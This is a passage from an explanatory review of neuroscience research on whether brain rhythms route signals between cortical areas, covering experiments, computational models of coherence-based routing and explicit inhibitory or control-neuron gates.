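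For example, suppose the receiver's own rhythm has a power of 1 at 60 cycles per second and 0.25 at 66, and the sender's rhythm always has a peak power of 1. With w = 0.35, a sender peaking at 60 has a squared coherence of 0.11 with the receiver. If the sender's peak moves to 66, the ratio of its power to the receiver's rises from 1 to 4, and the squared coherence triples to 0.33. The sender's signal and the connection are equally strong in both cases, but the receiver's own activity is weaker at 66 and dilutes the signal less.

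Dowdall and colleagues simulated the attention experiments with two senders, peaking at 62 and 66 cycles per second, and a receiver peaking at 60. When the receiver was an integrator, which passes slower inputs and weakens very fast ones, the faster sender was more coherent with it, as the attended sender was in the monkeys. When the receiver was a resonator, which amplifies inputs near its own preferred frequency, the faster sender was less coherent. Adding feedback from the receiver to the senders magnified the difference in coherence, which Dowdall and colleagues trace to how researchers compute coherence.

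They propose a different measure, explained power, which multiplies the squared coherence by the receiver's total power at the same frequency. In the example above, the receiver's total power is 1.12 at 60 cycles per second and 0.37 at 66. Explained power is 0.12 in both cases, correctly showing that the amount transmitted did not change. A frequency shift can also raise Granger causality, a common measure of the direction of influence based on how well one signal's past predicts another.

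These simulations show that the attention studies cannot distinguish CTC from source mixing, since both predict that an attended sender with a faster rhythm will be more coherent with V4. The frequency shift may still be useful to the brain, and Dowdall and colleagues say their model cannot settle how such shifts affect communication. A faster sender may be more effective because integrators respond better to fast input, or because its neurons fire more spikes, as V1 neurons do under attention in several studies. If the extra spikes are the reason, timing might contribute nothing.

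Two other observations weigh more directly against selective entrainment. A receiver entrained by a sender should oscillate at the sender's frequency, but Dowdall and colleagues point out that coherence in the attention studies rose as V1's and V4's frequencies moved further apart. They also cite a 2023 recording study suggesting that V1's gamma rhythm does not drive excitatory neurons in V4, whether or not the monkey attends to the stimulus. If that result holds up, V1's rhythm could appear in V4's field potential but have little effect on V4's output.

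### Driving the rhythm with light

Optogenetics lets researchers control a rhythm instead of only recording it. Lewis and colleagues used a virus to add a light-sensitive channel to excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats, so that light acted on them much as excitatory input does. Under constant light, the neurons produced a gamma rhythm with a peak around 70 cycles per second. Brighter light made the rhythm stronger and faster, with its peak ranging from 30 to 70 cycles per second.

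The researchers then made the light flicker regularly at five rates from 5 to 80 cycles per second. Spiking followed the light most closely at 40. At 80, the neurons responded differently on alternate cycles, which produced a slower rhythm at 40. Spikes trailed the light by about 5.5 milliseconds.

The most informative test used light whose brightness varied at random, with equal power at all frequencies up to 500 cycles per second. Such a signal has no correlation with its own past, so any pattern that regularly precedes spikes must come from how the neurons respond, not from the light. At an example site, the average light signal before a spike rose and fell at 75 cycles per second. At 13 sites in three cats, the influence of the light on the spikes peaked in the gamma band.

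The experiment shows that a piece of visual cortex favours gamma-rhythmic input, and because the researchers controlled the input, the effect is causal. But it is only indirect evidence about communication between areas, because light drove the recorded population itself and there was no sending area whose phase the researchers could shift. Light also raised firing rates, and in the ramp experiments it changed drive, power and frequency together. The cats were anaesthetised, so the experiment could not test attention.

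Ni and colleagues had already found strong gamma rhythms in cats under constant light in 2016. They also found that neurons' responses to an input, and the behaviour that followed, varied with the phase of the gamma rhythm when the input arrived. Lewis and colleagues count that as correlative support for CTC. This result shows more than coherence, because it concerns the effect of an input and not only the similarity of two signals.

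A resonance in cat cortex may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that only an integrator reproduces the attention results. Dowdall's resonator had a fixed preferred frequency of 60 cycles per second, while the resonant frequency in the cats changed with the amount of excitation. An attended stimulus might raise V4's resonant frequency along with the frequency of V1's rhythm, though nobody has shown this.

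An imposed rhythm also doesn't spread far by itself. Schneider, Tzanou and colleagues (2023), in *Cell-type-specific propagation of visual flicker*, showed flickering light to mice while recording from the thalamus, V1 and the hippocampus. Neurons in the thalamus locked strongly to flicker of up to 40 cycles per second, but locking was substantially weaker beyond the thalamus. Dowdall and colleagues mention another result, that gamma-rate flicker does not interact with the gamma rhythm V1 generates itself. Both findings suggest that a rhythmic input does not automatically entrain the area it reaches. They are only a limited problem for CTC, because flicker is an unusual stimulus and the theory allows some senders to fail.

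### The speed of change and the pulvinar

*Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* found that how strongly one cortical area influenced another changed quickly over time. Entrainment and resonance take time to build up, so the paper questions whether they could produce such fast changes in the signals from higher areas to lower ones.

The entrainment equation from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how long entrainment takes. In the example of successful capture, a receiver that starts half a cycle from its final lag comes within 10° of it in about 70 milliseconds, or three and a half cycles. With the pull weakened from 8 to 5.5, this takes about 130 milliseconds. Entrainment could therefore keep up with shifts of attention over a few hundred milliseconds, but not with changes from one cycle to the next.

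The same paper suggests that local circuits, or input from the pulvinar, might instead make target neurons more or less responsive at particular moments. The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, exchanges signals with many areas of the cortex, and modellers have proposed that it controls the phase relations between them. Silencing it with a drug might reduce both coherence and communication, but that alone would not be good evidence for CTC, because the drug would also deprive the cortical areas of pulvinar input. If that lowered the sender's gamma power, source mixing would predict the drop in coherence, and lower firing rates could explain the drop in communication. The experiment would help to decide the causal question only if firing rates and gamma power stayed the same.

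### Evidence from people

In people, researchers mostly stimulate and record from outside the skull. They can stimulate two brain areas at once with magnetic pulses (transcranial magnetic stimulation) or a weak rhythmic current (transcranial alternating current stimulation). Keitel and colleagues cite four studies of this kind, published between 2008 and 2022, as suggesting that phase synchronization between distant regions can be manipulated.

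A test of CTC must change synchronization and also show that the change affected how well signals got through. Stimulation adds current to both areas, which could change how strongly the neurons fire whatever the phase relation. Comparing in-phase stimulation of the two areas with stimulation half a cycle apart controls for much of this, since each area receives the same current either way. Even so, a scalp recording does not count spikes, so an effect on behaviour would not show that signals from one particular area got through better. Keitel and colleagues add that scalp recordings make it hard to tell whether an existing rhythm has shifted its phase or a previously silent population has started a new one.

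Whole-brain recordings can at least show how widely coherence and communication occur together. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head, to estimate the activity of 100 cortical regions in 30 people. Each person rested in the scanner for five to six minutes.

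To infer communication, they looked for moments when a region's activity departed sharply from its average. They estimated communication by correlating the next second of that region's signal with one second of signal from each region it connects to, delayed according to distance, and controlling for each region's past signal. They then measured phase coherence in the same stretches and checked whether it rose and fell with the estimate.

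Coherence tracked communication most closely in the alpha and beta bands (8–12 and 14–24 cycles per second), followed by high gamma (60–80), and less closely in theta (4–6) and low gamma (30–59). In most regions, at least two bands did about equally well. The relation was stronger in regions that handle one sense or movement than in association regions, which combine many kinds of information. The rank correlation between a region's position on the scale from the first type to the second and how well coherence tracked its communication was −0.52 for alpha, −0.46 for beta and −0.50 for high gamma. A smaller dataset of five people, with different equipment and a different division of the cortex, showed a similar layout.

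If coherence routes signals in people, it may not do so mainly in the gamma band. Madan Mohan and colleagues suggest that association regions use a more complex rhythmic mechanism, or perhaps one without rhythm.

But the results provide little evidence about causation. The estimate of communication and the measure of coherence came from the same signals, so they were likely to overlap anyway. The researchers shifted the signals in time to estimate how much overlap would arise trivially, and kept only relations that exceeded it. This control cannot exclude source mixing, in which a strong signal from one region raises both its correlation and its coherence with the next. The low score for gamma may also be partly an artefact. The correlations used the unfiltered signal, in which slow rhythms are much larger than fast ones, and the researchers note that fast fluctuations in the receiving region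 may reduce its correlation with the sender.

### A volley at a random moment

Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, came much closer to testing CTC's central claim. They gave V4 an extra input at random moments and checked whether the input's effect depended on V4's gamma phase when it arrived.

Two male macaques watched several shapes that continuously changed form. Before each trial, a cue marked one as the target, and the monkey had to release a lever when the target returned to its original shape. In the trials of interest, the target and one distractor fell within the area of the visual field to which the recorded V4 neurons responded. Only one of them fell within the smaller area covered by an electrode in V2, which sends signals to V4. In two thirds of trials, the researchers sent a single weak electrical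 pulse through the V2 electrode at a random time in each cycle of shape changes. The pulse made some V2 neurons fire, and the resulting volley reached V4 about 9 milliseconds later.

This artificial volley carried no useful information, so the more effectively it reached V4, the more it should disturb the task. Overall, the pulses raised the share of missed targets from 6.7% to 11.0% in one monkey and from 4.3% to 6.9% in the other. The researchers then sorted the pulses by phase. The monkeys missed 31.9% of targets when the volley arrived in the most effective quarter of V4's gamma cycle. They missed 15% when it arrived in the least effective quarter, barely more than the 12.5% without a pulse in the same analysis. Responses to detected targets were 45 and 70 milliseconds slower when the volley arrived in the most effective quarter, and were not significantly delayed when it arrived in the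 least effective one.

The spikes showed the same dependence. V4 neurons fired extra spikes 10 to 15 milliseconds after the pulse, but only if the phase of their rhythm lay between about 75° before its peak and 15° after it. This range covers a quarter of the cycle, or about 4 milliseconds at 60 cycles per second. Averaged over all phases, V4's firing barely changed after the pulse.

The pulses came at random times, so the phase at which each volley arrived was also random, which is an advantage over every recording study above. The pulse was the same at all phases and did not noticeably alter the progress of V4's rhythm. The slowing also depended on the extra spikes. When a volley arrived at the effective phase but failed to raise V4's firing above average, responses were no slower than without a pulse.

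The researchers also excluded several other explanations. The pulses did not shift the monkeys' gaze. Pretend pulses, assigned at random to trials without stimulation, produced no dependence on phase. A third explanation was that the disturbance happened in V2 and V4's phase merely reflected V2's. V4's rhythm is coupled to V2 neurons that process the target, and hardly at all to those that process the distractor. If V2's phase had been the cause, pulses at distractor sites should therefore have shown no dependence on V4's phase, but they showed a similarly strong one.

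The last comparison also helps test whether attention weakens the connection from the distractor's V2 neurons, as a simple gate would. If it did, even a well-timed volley along that connection should have disturbed V4 much less than one from the target's neurons. Drebitz and colleagues found no significant difference in the harm to behaviour. This fits CTC, in which the ignored pathway keeps its full strength and its natural signals fail because they arrive at the wrong moments. The evidence is not conclusive, since a real difference may have gone undetected, and a weakened volley might still be enough to disturb a demanding task.

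The main weakness is how the researchers selected their data. They analysed the effect of phase only in sessions where the pulses had increased misses, which kept 16 of 17 sessions from one monkey but only 26 of 40 from the other. They also required V4's gamma power to be at least 70% above baseline, which 119 of 162 recording sites met, and the analysis of behaviour used just 36 sites in a single layer of the cortex. Selecting sessions in which the pulses increased misses inflates their overall effect, but does not by itself make the effect depend on phase. The effective and ineffective quarters came from the highest and lowest points of the measured curve, so noise alone would produce a gap between them. The researchers therefore compared the gap with those in shuffled data, and found a probability of 0.0021 that chance would give a gap as large.

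Drebitz's team needed a strong gamma rhythm to measure phase reliably, so their result applies to moments when V4 has one. But *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* reports that gamma synchrony is often weak, intermittent or absent in awake animals under natural conditions, and that its strength varies with the size and contrast of the stimulus. If a strong gamma rhythm is present only some of the time, something else must route signals the rest of the time.

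Drebitz and colleagues conclude that phase can change the strength of an input without a change in the sending neurons' firing rate. The experiment strongly supports that claim for single volleys. It does not show that the brain selects an attended stimulus this way, because the volley was artificial and was detected only through the interference it caused. A natural signal is a series of many volleys and carries information that V4 passes on.

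### The experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would extend this result from one artificial volley to a signal that the animal uses. Two groups of V1 or V2 neurons, A and B, would respond to different stimuli and send signals to the same V4 neurons. The researchers would use light to shift all of A's volleys by a few milliseconds relative to V4's rhythm. Everything else about the senders would have to stay the same, including the number of spikes per volley, the frequency and power of each rhythm, and how tightly the spikes bunch.

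The experimenter must hold firing rates fixed in A and B, and in V4 until the volley arrives. V4's response must be free to change, since better transmission would increase it. To judge success, the experimenter would have to measure how well V4's spikes follow changes in A's stimulus, and whether the animal can still report those changes. Coherence cannot serve as the measure, because it stays the same if A's volleys all arrive half a cycle later.

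Delaying A's volleys by a whole cycle would be a useful control. If the cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond delay puts the volleys at the opposite phase, while a 20-millisecond delay returns them to the original phase. If delay itself impaired transmission, the longer delay would impair it at least as much as the shorter one. Under CTC, transmission should fail at 10 milliseconds and recover at 20. Under simple source mixing, in which the input has the same effect at every phase, transmission should be the same with either delay as with none.

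The receiver, V4, may follow the shift and, by the estimate above, could fall back into step with A within 70 to 130 milliseconds. A's signal would then get through again. The researchers would therefore have to measure transmission during the first few cycles, or track V4's phase continuously and keep adjusting the light. The tracking would have to be fast because gamma cycles are irregular.

If transmission didn't change with phase, CTC would be wrong about that pathway, even if researchers had recorded strong coherence there. If transmission did change, phase would have a causal role in passing on natural signals, but attention might still work mainly by raising firing rates. To test that, the researchers would have the animal attend to A while they shifted A's volleys by half a cycle. CTC predicts that V4 would then stop following A, even though the animal was still trying to attend to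 it. If the researchers also moved B's volleys into V4's window, CTC predicts that V4 would respond as if the animal were attending to B.

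## Computer models that route signals by rhythm

Simulations can test whether routing signals by coherence would work and what it would require, but not whether the brain does it. The modeller sets every rhythm and connection, so nothing unmeasured can change alongside the phase. The modeller can also remove the spikes and check whether the routing still works, which the builder of a coarse emulation needs to know.

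### Filtering a target from distractors

Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, tested how accurately a receiver could recover one signal from several that arrive together. Each input in their model is a network of 10,000 neurons that represents the tilt of a line, as a patch of visual cortex might. One network is the target and the others are distractors. All of them fire at the same average rate and send spikes to the same eight receiving units. Each unit receives spikes from neurons with similar preferred tilts in every network, so only the timing of a spike can reveal which network it came from.

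The receiver multiplies its input at each moment by a gain that rises and falls with the target's rhythm. The gain can be negative, in which case an arriving spike counts against the total, as it might when inhibition outweighs excitation. The receiver then adds up the result over 100 milliseconds. Let g(t) be the gain and m(t) an input's firing rate divided by its own average. The input's weight in the total is

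weight = average of g(t) × m(t) over the 100 milliseconds

Suppose the gain is a cosine wave at 50 cycles per second, and the target's m(t) is 1 plus the same wave. The target's weight is then ½. Two distractors that send as many spikes as the target each have a weight of 0. The neurons of the first fire without a common rhythm, so its m(t) is 1 and its weight is the average of the gain, which is zero. The second has a rhythm of 40 cycles per second, and the product of its m(t) and the gain averages to zero over the 100 milliseconds.

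Distractors in the target's own frequency band are harder to remove. If a distractor at 50 cycles per second is out of step with the gain by an angle θ, its weight is ½ cos θ. When θ varies at random between readings, the weight averages to zero, and in this sense a lack of coherence blocks communication. But on any single reading the weight can be anything from −½ to ½, with a typical size of 0.35 against the target's 0.5, so the distractor adds a different error to each reading.

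Akam and Kullmann measured accuracy as one over the mean squared error of the estimated tilt, a lower bound on Fisher information. At an average of 1 spike per second per neuron, accuracy was 5.7 times higher with rhythmless distractors than with distractors that oscillated incoherently in the target's frequency band. At 10 spikes per second it was 27.8 times higher, so the typical error was about five times smaller. The gap widens because higher firing rates average out the randomness of single spikes, while interference from the distractors grows with the signal.

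Good routing therefore requires the distractors to differ from the target in frequency or strength of rhythm, or to keep a consistent phase difference from it. The target's rhythm must also be strong. Raising its synchrony from 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved accuracy 26-fold. The receiver also has to add up its input over at least two cycles of the target's rhythm, which takes about 40 milliseconds at 50 cycles per second and 200 milliseconds at 10, so slow rhythms carry quickly changing signals poorly.

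The monkey recordings that best support CTC do not clearly meet these conditions. Bosman's team found that the attended V1 rhythm was only about 4% faster than the ignored one. At 60 cycles per second, the difference is 2.4 cycles per second, so the two rhythms drift apart by only a quarter of a cycle in 100 milliseconds. By the formula above, the ignored input could have a weight as high as 0.45, nearly equal to the target's. The filter could still work if the attended rhythm kept a steady lead over the ignored one. Bosman's team suggested that a slow rhythm might produce such a lead by repeatedly resetting both, but did not directly examine the phase relation between the two V1 sites. Akam and Kullmann conclude that a change in coherence alone, with no change in the frequency, phase or strength of the rhythms, is more likely to be a consequence of altered signal flow than its cause.

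In the main version of the model, an outside control signal supplies the receiver with the target's rhythm. In a second version, the receiver derives its gain from the combined input. This version worked as well as the first when the distractors had no rhythm or a very different frequency, but it failed when they shared the target's frequency band, because nothing in the combined input distinguished the target. Even where it worked, another mechanism had to ensure that only the target oscillated at the receiver's preferred frequency.

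The accuracy figures are upper limits because Akam and Kullmann optimized an abstract receiver. They thought that the biologically detailed models of the time performed substantially worse. But the abstraction is useful for designing an emulation because the receiver selects signals using only a single curve of gain against time, and its output is a firing rate. The input spikes contribute randomness, which a model could add in other ways.

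### A rhythm from the thalamus

In the 2017 spiking-neuron model by Quax and colleagues, the pulvinar supplies the control signal. The pulvinar sends an alpha rhythm of 10 cycles per second to two cortical areas, where it organizes the areas' own gamma rhythms. Coherence and signal transfer were greatest when the two alpha inputs were a quarter of a cycle apart. Priscilla Greenwood and Lawrence Ward later showed that the best offset between the alpha inputs matches the offset between the gamma rhythms. They also reproduced the results with a rate model, which has no spikes. It represents each area with one equation for excitatory activity and one for inhibitory activity, and noise sustains an oscillation that would otherwise die away.

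Their 2024 paper, *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, adds a selection mechanism. Each stimulus has its own channel from V1 to V2 and its own source of alpha in the pulvinar. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a group of inhibitory neurons, can silence any of these sources. To attend to the red patch, higher areas excite the reticular neurons that block the alpha for green. A very bright stimulus can also outcompete its rivals within the reticular nucleus. So a control signal determines the selection before the rhythms carry it out, and it works much like a gate because it determines whether alpha reaches a channel.

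Greenwood and Ward illustrate the effect of phase with two runs of the model. The coherence between V1 and V2 was 0.64 with matching offsets and 0.51 with the alpha inputs half a cycle away from the match. They also measured how much higher V2's oscillation peaked than V1's in the quarter of a second after a signal began. This peak signal effect was 24.5 with matched phase and 15.35 with mismatched phase.

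The results are less impressive when averaged over ten runs. Coherence was 0.69 with matched phase and 0.45 with mismatched phase, a larger gap than before. But phase made no detectable difference to the peak signal effect, which was 17.6 with matched phase and 18.0 with mismatched phase, with a standard error of about 1. The average effect over the 100 milliseconds around the peak was larger with matched phase, at 6.5 compared with 4.5.

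The likely reason is that the equations are linear, so V2's activity is the sum of its responses to V1, to the alpha rhythm and to noise. A signal from V1 therefore adds the same amount to V2 whatever the phase. Matched alpha inputs raise coherence by adding similar waves to both areas, and they can change the height of the measured peaks, but they cannot help the signal get through. This makes the model weaker evidence about emulation. It reproduces the spiking network's main results without spikes, but it lacks the feature that CTC depends on, an input whose effect varies with the receiver's phase.

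In Greenwood and Ward's model, the mechanism worked only in what they call a "sweet spot" of parameter values. When they strengthened the connection from V1 to V2 from 0.5 to 0.8, the peak signal effect roughly tripled, to 54 with alpha and 52 without it. When they removed the connection and kept a strong alpha input, coherence was still 0.53, although no signal could pass. When they removed V2's own rhythm, the signal still raised V2's average activity, and coherence reached 0.75. They conclude that coherence resulting from communication might operate alongside CTC or replace it. They suggest the brain might use CTC for attended stimuli and the other mechanism for the rest.

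### Patterns that organize themselves

A routing pattern can also arise without a controller. Battaglia, Witt and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic effective connectivity of inter-areal brain circuits*, simulated two identical areas that excite each other through equally strong connections. If inhibition within the areas is strong and the coupling between them is weak, the symmetrical arrangement is unstable, and one area's rhythm settles into a steady lead over the other's. Activity in the leading area then helps to predict later activity in the lagging one, with no significant influence in the other direction. With stronger coupling, the lagging area also has some influence on the leading one, and with still stronger coupling, the two areas continually swap the lead.

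A brief pulse to one area can reverse the direction of routing if it arrives in a narrow part of the cycle, where it shifts the phase far enough for the rhythms to settle into the opposite arrangement. At most other phases, even a fairly strong pulse changes nothing. Random noise also reverses the direction occasionally, but typically only after seconds, which is too slow to be useful. The circuit can therefore hold a routing pattern by itself, but it needs a well-timed input to switch on demand.

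Battaglia and colleagues built the model twice, once with thousands of spiking neurons per area and once with a single firing-rate variable per area. The two versions settled into matching phase relations, and a theory based on phase predicted well when a pulse would reverse the direction in each. This supports a rhythmic rate model better than the alpha model does, because in this model the effect of an input depends on when it arrives.

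A neuron in the spiking version fires only about once every five or six cycles, so the set of neurons that fire on a given cycle can carry much more information than the regular rhythm. The researchers then strengthened selected connections between pairs of neurons and measured how much of one neuron's firing pattern reached its partner. Transmission was nearly perfect from the leading area to the lagging one, but in the other direction the strengthened connections did no better than ordinary ones. When the lead reversed, the direction of good transmission also reversed within one or two cycles.

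The rate version has no individual neurons, so it cannot repeat this test. It preserves the switch but not a message encoded in the pattern of spikes. Battaglia's team do not claim that the brain uses such a code. The rate version would preserve a message carried by the firing rates of different groups of neurons if it modeled each group separately.

*Routing by spontaneous synchronization* (Schünemann and Ernst, 2023) models two V1 populations that send signals to one V4 population, as in the two-patch example. Neurons in each V1 population trigger one another, so their spikes come in bursts of varying size. V4 responds only to bursts above a threshold size. Each V1 population also has a small control population, which inhibition normally silences. Attention to one stimulus lifts that inhibition, and the extra input from the control population makes the attended V1 population fire in larger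 bursts.

The synchrony in this model arises spontaneously, but attention still selects the stimulus from outside. In the simulations, the attended population fired 30% faster than its rival, and V4's activity followed the attended signal 60% more closely. Without the threshold for bursts, that 60% advantage would be only 30%. Phase coherence between V1 and V4 was up to 2.76 times higher for the attended population, much as in recordings, yet Schünemann and Ernst show that the routing would work equally well if the bursts came in random order with no rhythm. An experimenter recording from a brain that worked this way would therefore have good reason to believe in CTC, even though the routing didn't need rhythm.

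### Coherence and communication from normalization

In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, coherence and communication share a cause, as the previous section described. Removing normalization from the model circuit eliminates the peaks in both. Raising stimulus contrast moves both peaks from about 20 cycles per second at 10% contrast to about 40 at higher contrasts. The circuit consists of rate equations and doesn't simulate spikes.

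The theory also includes a form of selection. V1 exchanges signals with V4 and with V5, an area that processes motion. V4 and V5 have identical properties except for the strength of their feedback to V1. When V5's feedback is stronger, V1's activity predicts activity in V5 better than activity in V4, and the reverse happens when V4's is stronger. So the model routes signals by a feedback gain that the modeller sets, and coherence is a by-product of the circuit.

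This is encouraging for replacing coherence with a gain, but here one sender favours one of two receivers, whereas attending to the red or green patch requires one receiver to favour one of two senders. "Communication" in the theory also means how well small fluctuations in one area predict those in another. Fluctuations in one area could predict those in its neighbour well even if the area didn't pass on information about the stimulus that matters for the task.

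### Rhythms without spikes

Some rate equations fail to reproduce the rhythms. The standard kind, which goes back to Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan in 1972, gives a population's average firing rate as a function of its input. Devalle, Roxin and Montbrió (2017), in *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism*, applied such equations to interneurons that inhibit one another. Spiking simulations of these networks readily produce gamma rhythms, but the standard equations always settle to a steady rate unless the modeller adds an artificial delay, because they don't track how close the neurons are to threshold. Neurons that approach threshold together also fire and reset together, and two populations with the same average rate can differ in how synchronized their neurons are.

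Adding the population's average voltage fixes the problem. Let r be the firing rate, V the average voltage, I the total input, τ the time constant of the neurons and Δ the spread of inputs across them. In suitable units,

τ × rate of change of r = Δ/(πτ) + 2rV

τ × rate of change of V = V² + I − (πτr)²

When V is high, r grows quickly. A high r then pushes V down through the last term, which represents neurons resetting after they spike, and r falls again. With inhibitory synapses of the right speed, this becomes a lasting rhythm. An input acts on V, and V affects r by an amount that depends on r, so the same input can have different effects at different points in the cycle, which is impossible with linear equations.

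Reyner-Parra and Huguet (2022), in *Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models*, used equations of this kind to test CTC. Their eight-variable model of a PING circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells matched the firing rates in a simulation of 10,000 spiking neurons. The circuit's own rhythm ran at about 41 cycles per second, or one cycle every 24 milliseconds. They then gave the circuit rhythmic external input and measured communication by how much the excitatory cells' response changed when the input became stronger.

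When the input's frequency was close to the circuit's own, the circuit locked to it, but a stronger input hardly increased the synchrony of the excitatory cells. A faster input had a clear effect on synchrony and kept the circuit locked to it better when there was a distractor. This fits the faster gamma rhythm that attention produces in V1. A pulse at the right phase could also switch the circuit from one of two similar inputs to the other, as in the simulations by Battaglia and colleagues. The study shows that a rate model can route by coherence, at least with this circuit and a simple rhythmic input.

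The match with the spiking network is exact only if the population is infinitely large, all its neurons follow one simplified equation, and their constant inputs have a particular bell-shaped distribution with very long tails. *Macroscopic phase resetting-curves determine oscillatory coherence and signal transfer* relies on similar conditions to reduce the interaction between coupled circuits to a single equation for their phases, though its simulations with more realistic neurons showed similar synchrony. Real circuits will deviate from the equations, and the modeller would have to check by how much. Schaffer, Ostojic and Abbott (2013), in *A Complex-Valued Firing-Rate Model That Approximates the Dynamics of Spiking Networks*, offer an approximation that applies to three common neuron models and is almost as simple as a standard rate model. It represents the activity with complex numbers,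 which have both a size and an angle.

### Phase as a stored number

A model could go further and store each population's phase directly, without computing the rise and fall of its activity. Some artificial networks already do something like this. *GASPnet* (2025) gives each artificial neuron an ordinary activation, gives neurons at the same position in a layer a shared phase, and synchronizes the phases with an attention mechanism. Its tests used fairly small datasets, and the network has no temporal dynamics.

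Hays (2026), in *Selective Synchronization Attention*, applies the idea to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a weight for how much each token should influence each other one. Hays gives every token a frequency and a phase, and derives the weights from the theory of coupled oscillators. If Δω is the difference between two tokens' frequencies, the weight is

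weight = J × √(1 − (Δω / KrJ)²) if Δω is at most KrJ, and 0 otherwise

Here K is the overall strength of coupling, r is how closely the phases of all the tokens agree, and J is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the frequencies move apart. With r and J set to 1, the formula describes the settled state of the entrainment equation from the second section. The weight is then 0.78, the cosine of 39°, for the sender that entrained the receiver in that section and settled 39° ahead of it, and 0 for the sender whose coupling was too weak to entrain it.

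This network calculates in one step the state that oscillators would reach, without oscillating itself, and uses the result as an explicit gate. The stored phases matter only through r, so two tokens with opposite phases get the same weight as two with equal phases, unlike in CTC. Hays tested only untrained blocks, so it is not yet known whether the gates route anything useful. These blocks processed text 1.6 to 3.2 times more slowly than a standard Transformer block.

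An emulation that used the same shortcut would switch immediately, leaving out the 70 to 130 milliseconds that locking was estimated to take. A rhythmic rate model computes how locking develops as well as the final state, provided that it updates every millisecond or two and responds to input differently at different phases. It can do this without spikes, so a modeller can leave them out and still route signals by coherence.

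## Explicit gates in place of rhythms

Rhythmic rate models leave out spikes but still have to simulate every gamma cycle. A gated model also averages over the cycles, so it needs another way to favour the red patch over the green one. Modellers had designed gates for this well before Fries proposed CTC. Most of these designs build the gate out of neurons, which makes it easier to ask whether a brain could contain one.

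### Control neurons

Charles Anderson and David Van Essen's *Shifter circuits* (1987) proposed a general strategy for controlling how signals flow between arrays of neurons in the visual pathway. Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen's *A Neurobiological Model of Visual Attention and Invariant Pattern Recognition* (1993) extended it to explain how people recognize objects regardless of position or size. In their model, a circuit passes whatever falls inside a movable window of attention to higher visual areas in a standard position and size, so memory needs only one or a few versions of each object.

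Each output neuron adds up its inputs, and control neurons set the weights:

output i = sum over j of w_ij × input j

w_ij = sum over k of c_k × Γ_ijk

Here c_k is the activity of control neuron k, between 0 and 1, and Γ_ijk is a fixed number that sets how strongly that neuron affects the connection from input j to output i. With one control neuron for the red patch at 0.9 and one for the green patch at 0.1, the formula reduces to the simple gate described at the start.

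In the model, each control neuron receives a signal that measures how well the input it would let through matches a target pattern, and the control neurons inhibit one another until one wins. During search, the target is a blurred blob, so the window moves to the brightest or largest object. During recognition, the target is whatever pattern an associative memory is settling on. In a simulation with the letters A and C on a 22-by-22 grid, the window settled on the A, which was brighter overall, and the memory identified it. The winning control neurons then inhibited themselves, and the window moved to the C. The simulation did not include voluntary attention.

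One control neuron per connection would take an enormous number of neurons, so Olshausen and colleagues had each one control a block of about 1,000 synapses. This requires roughly 250,000 control neurons for the first stage. They proposed the pulvinar as the controller because it exchanges signals with every area on the recognition pathway and probably has enough neurons. The evidence from pulvinar damage was mixed, since the damage impaired attention but animals could still do some simple recognition tasks, such as telling a large N from a Z.

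Olshausen and colleagues also argued against models that route by synchrony, because no part of such a model explicitly encodes which connections are effective at a given moment. Control neurons do encode this, so other areas can read the position and size of the attended object from them, or direct attention by changing their activity. This is an engineering advantage, but it could make an emulation less faithful. If the brain routes by coherence, it may have no separate record of its routing, and a model with control neurons would add one.

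### Gates made from inhibition

Vogels and Abbott (2009), in *Gating multiple signals through detailed balance of excitation and inhibition*, proposed a gate that is closed by default. Each excitatory signal also drives nearby inhibitory neurons, whose inhibition cancels it. If r is the sender's rate, w_E and w_I are the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory routes, and g_E and g_I are their gains (how strongly the neurons on each route respond), then

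net input = (g_E w_E − g_I w_I) × r

With all four numbers at 1, the net input is zero. Raising g_E to 1.2 and lowering g_I to 0.8 raises it to 0.4r. Vogels and Abbott showed that such changes can gate several signals in large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons.

The cancellation works poorly for brief signals because the inhibition arrives a little after the excitation. Kremkow, Aertsen and Kumar (2010), in *Gating of Signal Propagation in Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that balance does not control bursts lasting up to a few tens of milliseconds. In their network of 28,125 simulated neurons, a balanced gate blocked the steady part of a signal but let through the burst at its start. This leak should be smaller if inhibition matches excitation to within 10 milliseconds, a condition that *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus* calls tight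 balance.

Kremkow and colleagues controlled the bursts by changing the delay between excitation and inhibition. By default, a volley about 3.5 milliseconds wide got through their gate, while one 7 milliseconds wide died out. A brief input that made the inhibitory neurons fire earlier blocked the narrow volley, and a brief input that delayed or suppressed them let the wide volley through. In the example they analysed, transmission was weak when the delay was under about 1 millisecond and strong when it was over 2. The gate therefore depends on millisecond timing even though it has no rhythm.

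Inhibition can also act on single dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input. Yang, Murray and Wang (2016), in *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating*, modelled a pyramidal cell that receives visual and auditory signals on different dendrites. Interneurons called SST cells inhibit the dendrites, and others called VIP cells inhibit the SST cells. Activating the right VIP cells therefore frees the dendrites that carry the visual signal while the auditory ones stay inhibited. Wang and Yang (2018), in *A disinhibitory circuit motif and flexible information routing in the brain*, report that this works even if the connections between these cells are random, because each SST cell contacts only a few of the many branches. The mechanism requires signals from different pathways to end on different branches, and in 2018 there was no direct evidence that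 they do. Wang and Yang treat synchrony as another gating mechanism, which might operate alongside this one.

Training can produce such a gate without anyone designing it. In *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026) trained networks of firing-rate units to compare two successive stimuli. A cue indicated whether to give a positive answer for a match or for a mismatch. In a harder version, each stimulus had two parts, and a second cue indicated which part to attend to. The researchers trained 20 networks on each task to more than 95% accuracy.

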